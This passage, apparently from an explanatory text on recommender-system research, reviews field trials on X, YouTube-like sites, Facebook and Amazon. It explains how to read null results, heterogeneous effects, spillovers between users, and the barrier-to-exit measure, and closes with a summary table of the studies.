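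The timing of the measurement also mattered. In short surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger (by 5.05 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 3.68 points). The survey after the study found no significant effect on either emotion. They take this to mean that the effects were probably short-lived. But the later survey asked people to recall a week of emotions on a five-point scale, so it may also have been too coarse to detect the difference.

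### Behaviour and attitudes in the same trial

In the MovieLens trial, recommendations changed both what people expected of a film and whether they watched it. Political attitudes often follow behaviour less closely. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. This let them set the recommendations themselves, although the site did not personalise them from viewing history.

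In the first three of the four studies, each participant saw a starting video and then chose four more, each from a set of four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched under the balanced policy, and three did under the slanted policy. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the researchers surveyed participants about a week before the session and immediately after it. The final samples totalled 6,044 people.

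The slanted recommendation policy changed what people watched but had little effect on their attitudes. Averaged over the three studies, it raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points compared with the balanced policy, and lowered that share among conservatives by 12 points. After correcting for the number of tests, Liu and colleagues found significant effects on policy attitudes in only two comparisons, both in the third study. Conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

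Viewing can change without any change in the viewers. Suppose Ruth starts with a liberal video and then picks at random. Under the slanted policy, her next video is liberal with probability 75%. The one after that is liberal with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, and the last two with probabilities of about 56% and 53%. The average is 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced policy. The different slates alone would produce a gap of 12 points, which is as large as the gap among conservatives and twice the gap among liberals.

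Other trials, including the Facebook and Instagram experiments, have also changed behaviour without detectably changing attitudes. Liu and colleagues describe another such trial of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues report that their trial of hostile posts changed feelings towards the other party but produced no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. A platform that monitored only engagement might therefore have missed the effect. However, the repost rate was 0.46% among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group. A fall of more than a third would matter to a platform, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance. It is therefore safer not to cite this trial as evidence that showing fewer hostile posts leaves engagement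 unchanged.

### What a null result rules out

Researchers call a result null when its confidence interval includes zero, but the effects it rules out depend on where the interval ends. For conservatives in the gun-control study, the interval for the effect of slanted recommendations ended at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale averages answers to five-point questions, so moving one step to the right on every question raises a person's score by 0.25. If 16% of people moved that far, the average effect would be 0.04 (0.16 × 0.25). The study gives good evidence against a larger average effect from one session, but it doesn't rule out 5% of people moving one step, which would produce an effect of about 0.01, well inside the interval.

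A null result is more informative if the study could have detected effects of a plausible size. Liu and colleagues calculate that their first three studies could reliably have detected effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. These studies did detect an effect of the starting video on moderates who then received slanted recommendations, so the survey questions were sensitive enough to measure a change in attitude. The fourth study recruited 1,032 people to watch a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage. Sequences that grew more extreme had no detectable effect compared with sequences that stayed equally extreme, but the side the videos took did affect moderates.

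The four studies can't show what a year of viewing would do, or whether effects accumulate or fade. If each session moved a viewer by 0.001 and the effect never faded, a hundred sessions would add up to 0.1, but no study of this size could detect the effect of a single session. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group, but they note that 23 minutes is long by the standards of the field. In the comparable experiments they reviewed, people saw the persuasive material for a median of 101 seconds.

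Switching off X's algorithm had no significant effect on the overall index of attitudes. The estimate was 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a P value of 0.453. Those two figures imply a standard error of about 0.023 and a confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off had undone what switching it on did to the other group, the estimate would have been near −0.12, far outside that interval. The two effects are therefore asymmetric, which a difference in statistical significance alone would not show.

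### Opposite effects inside an average

In the gun-control study, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less under the slanted policy. In the third study, on the minimum wage, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes more. Pooling equal numbers of both would give an average increase of 1.2 minutes, which looks negligible next to a 23-minute session. The researchers could separate the two groups because they had assigned the starting videos, but they couldn't have if the opposite reactions had come from an unmeasured trait.

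The effect of X's algorithm also seems to have differed by party. Gauthier and colleagues found that Republicans and independents accounted for the shift in attitudes, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but their sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If Democrats made up 46% of the group, as they did of the whole sample, and their views did not change at all, an average effect of 0.12 would mean an effect of about 0.22 on everyone else.

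A recommender could also plausibly shift different people's attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues note that two earlier field experiments showed people more content from the other political side, and one found less polarisation while the other found more. If equal numbers of people reacted each way, the effects would cancel out in a trial's average, like the changes in watch time under the video app's finer personalisation. In their own trial, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences in the effect between groups of participants, including between supporters of different parties.

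### Changes that pass between people

All of these trials randomised individuals. The analysis then assumes that a person's outcome depends only on her own feed, which is doubtful on a social network.

Let Y(A, p) be the average outcome for a user with policy A when a share p of the other users also have A. A trial that gives A to a share p of users and B to the rest measures

Y(A, p) − Y(B, p)

If the platform moves everyone from B to A, the effect is

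Y(A, 1) − Y(B, 0)

Suppose an engagement-ranked feed makes Ruth 2 points more hostile to the other party through what she reads herself. If everyone else has that feed too, her friends read angrier stories and repeat them to her, which adds another 3 points. In a trial on 1% of users, friends add only about 0.03 points, and they add it in both groups, so it cancels out and the trial measures an effect of 2. A full launch would have an effect of 5. A trial on half of all users would still measure 2, because friends would then add 1.5 points in both groups.

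A trial can also overstate the effect of a launch. If an app recommends a small restaurant to 1% of its users, many of them may eat there, but if it recommends the restaurant to everyone, most of those who go will find it full.

Creators also respond to changes in ranking, but a small trial gives them no reason to. The extension changed the feeds of about a thousand people, so no one who posts on X would have noticed a smaller audience. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, some creators might write fewer of them, which would make the effect of a launch larger than the trial suggests. Others might learn to phrase hostile posts so that the language model missed them, which would make the effect smaller. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their studies, like nearly all research on YouTube, hold the supply of videos largely fixed.

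The chronological feed in the X trial was affected in the same way, because its posts came from people who mostly used the algorithmic feed and may have been writing for it. The trial measures what changes when one person turns the algorithm on while the rest of X stays as it is, so it cannot show how X would differ if it had never had the algorithm.

Researchers can capture some of these effects by randomising whole groups, such as towns or circles of friends, so that a person and most of the people she talks to have the same recommendation policy. The estimates are less precise, however. If people in the same town strongly affect one another, 10,000 users in 50 towns provide closer to 50 independent observations than 10,000. The method also misses some effects, because friendships cross town boundaries and a creator with a national audience will respond to the average of both policies.

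### A trend without a second policy

Randomised trials last for minutes or weeks, but people use recommenders for years. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) studied two decades of Amazon book ratings using barrier-to-exit, a measure that Rakova and Chowdhury introduced in 2019. It is meant to capture how much effort a user must make before her ratings show that her preferences have changed.

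For each period, a user's score for a category such as thrillers is

c = Σ m_j r_j

where r_j is her rating of book j, from 1 to 5, and m_j is how closely the book belongs to the category, from 0 to 1. Her recent scores define a band that extends two standard deviations either side of their average. If her score goes from above the band to below it, she counts as having changed her preference, and the barrier is the sum of her scores inside the band on the way down. Suppose Ruth's thriller score starts above the band, passes through 8, 7 and 5, and then drops below it. Her barrier is 20. If she had passed through only 8 and 5, it would have been 13.

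Rystrøm found 84,806 such changes among about 51,000 users, out of some 15 million in the data. After adjustment for how many ratings people gave, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year between 1998 and 2018, or about 43% in total.

This is weak evidence that Amazon's recommender made it harder for people to change, because there is no other recommendation policy to compare it with. Over those twenty years, Amazon's customers, its stock of books and people's reasons for posting reviews all changed along with the recommender. If later customers lost interest in a genre more gradually, the barrier would have risen whatever Amazon recommended. The early years also have few observations, which makes the trend harder to estimate.

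The measure has other problems. Amazon's recommender also draws on purchases and browsing, which the data don't include, and people write reviews partly to inform other shoppers. Most customers rate too few books to have a barrier. A user whose score drops from above the band to below it in one step has no barrier either, so the measure leaves out the people who changed most easily. Rystrøm accepts that the result is not a "smoking gun" for manipulation, and calls for measures that cover nearly all users and allow comparisons between systems.

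### The studies side by side

The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Study | Policy and baseline | Outcome | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram experiments | Chronological feed against the usual algorithm | Engagement and political attitudes | During the 2020 US election | Less engagement; no detectable effect on attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on (1,206 users) | X's algorithm against a chronological feed | Index of political attitudes | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (0.04 to 0.21) |
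| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off (3,759 users) | Chronological feed against X's algorithm | Index of political attitudes | 7 weeks | No detectable effect (about −0.03 to 0.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts (727 users) | Reranked feed against X's normal ranking | Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | 7 days | 2.11 degrees warmer (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts (529 users) | Reranked feed against X's normal ranking | Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | 7 days | 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79) |
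| Liu and colleagues, first three studies (6,044 people) | Slanted against balanced recommendations | Videos chosen and policy attitudes | 23 minutes on average | Choices moved 6 to 12 points among liberals and conservatives; few effects on attitudes, none above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, fourth study (1,032 people) | Increasingly extreme videos against equally extreme ones | Policy attitudes | One session | No detectable effect |
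| Rystrøm (about 51,000 users) | Amazon's recommender, with no baseline policy | Barrier-to-exit | 1998 to 2018 | Growth of 1.8% a year, cause unknown |
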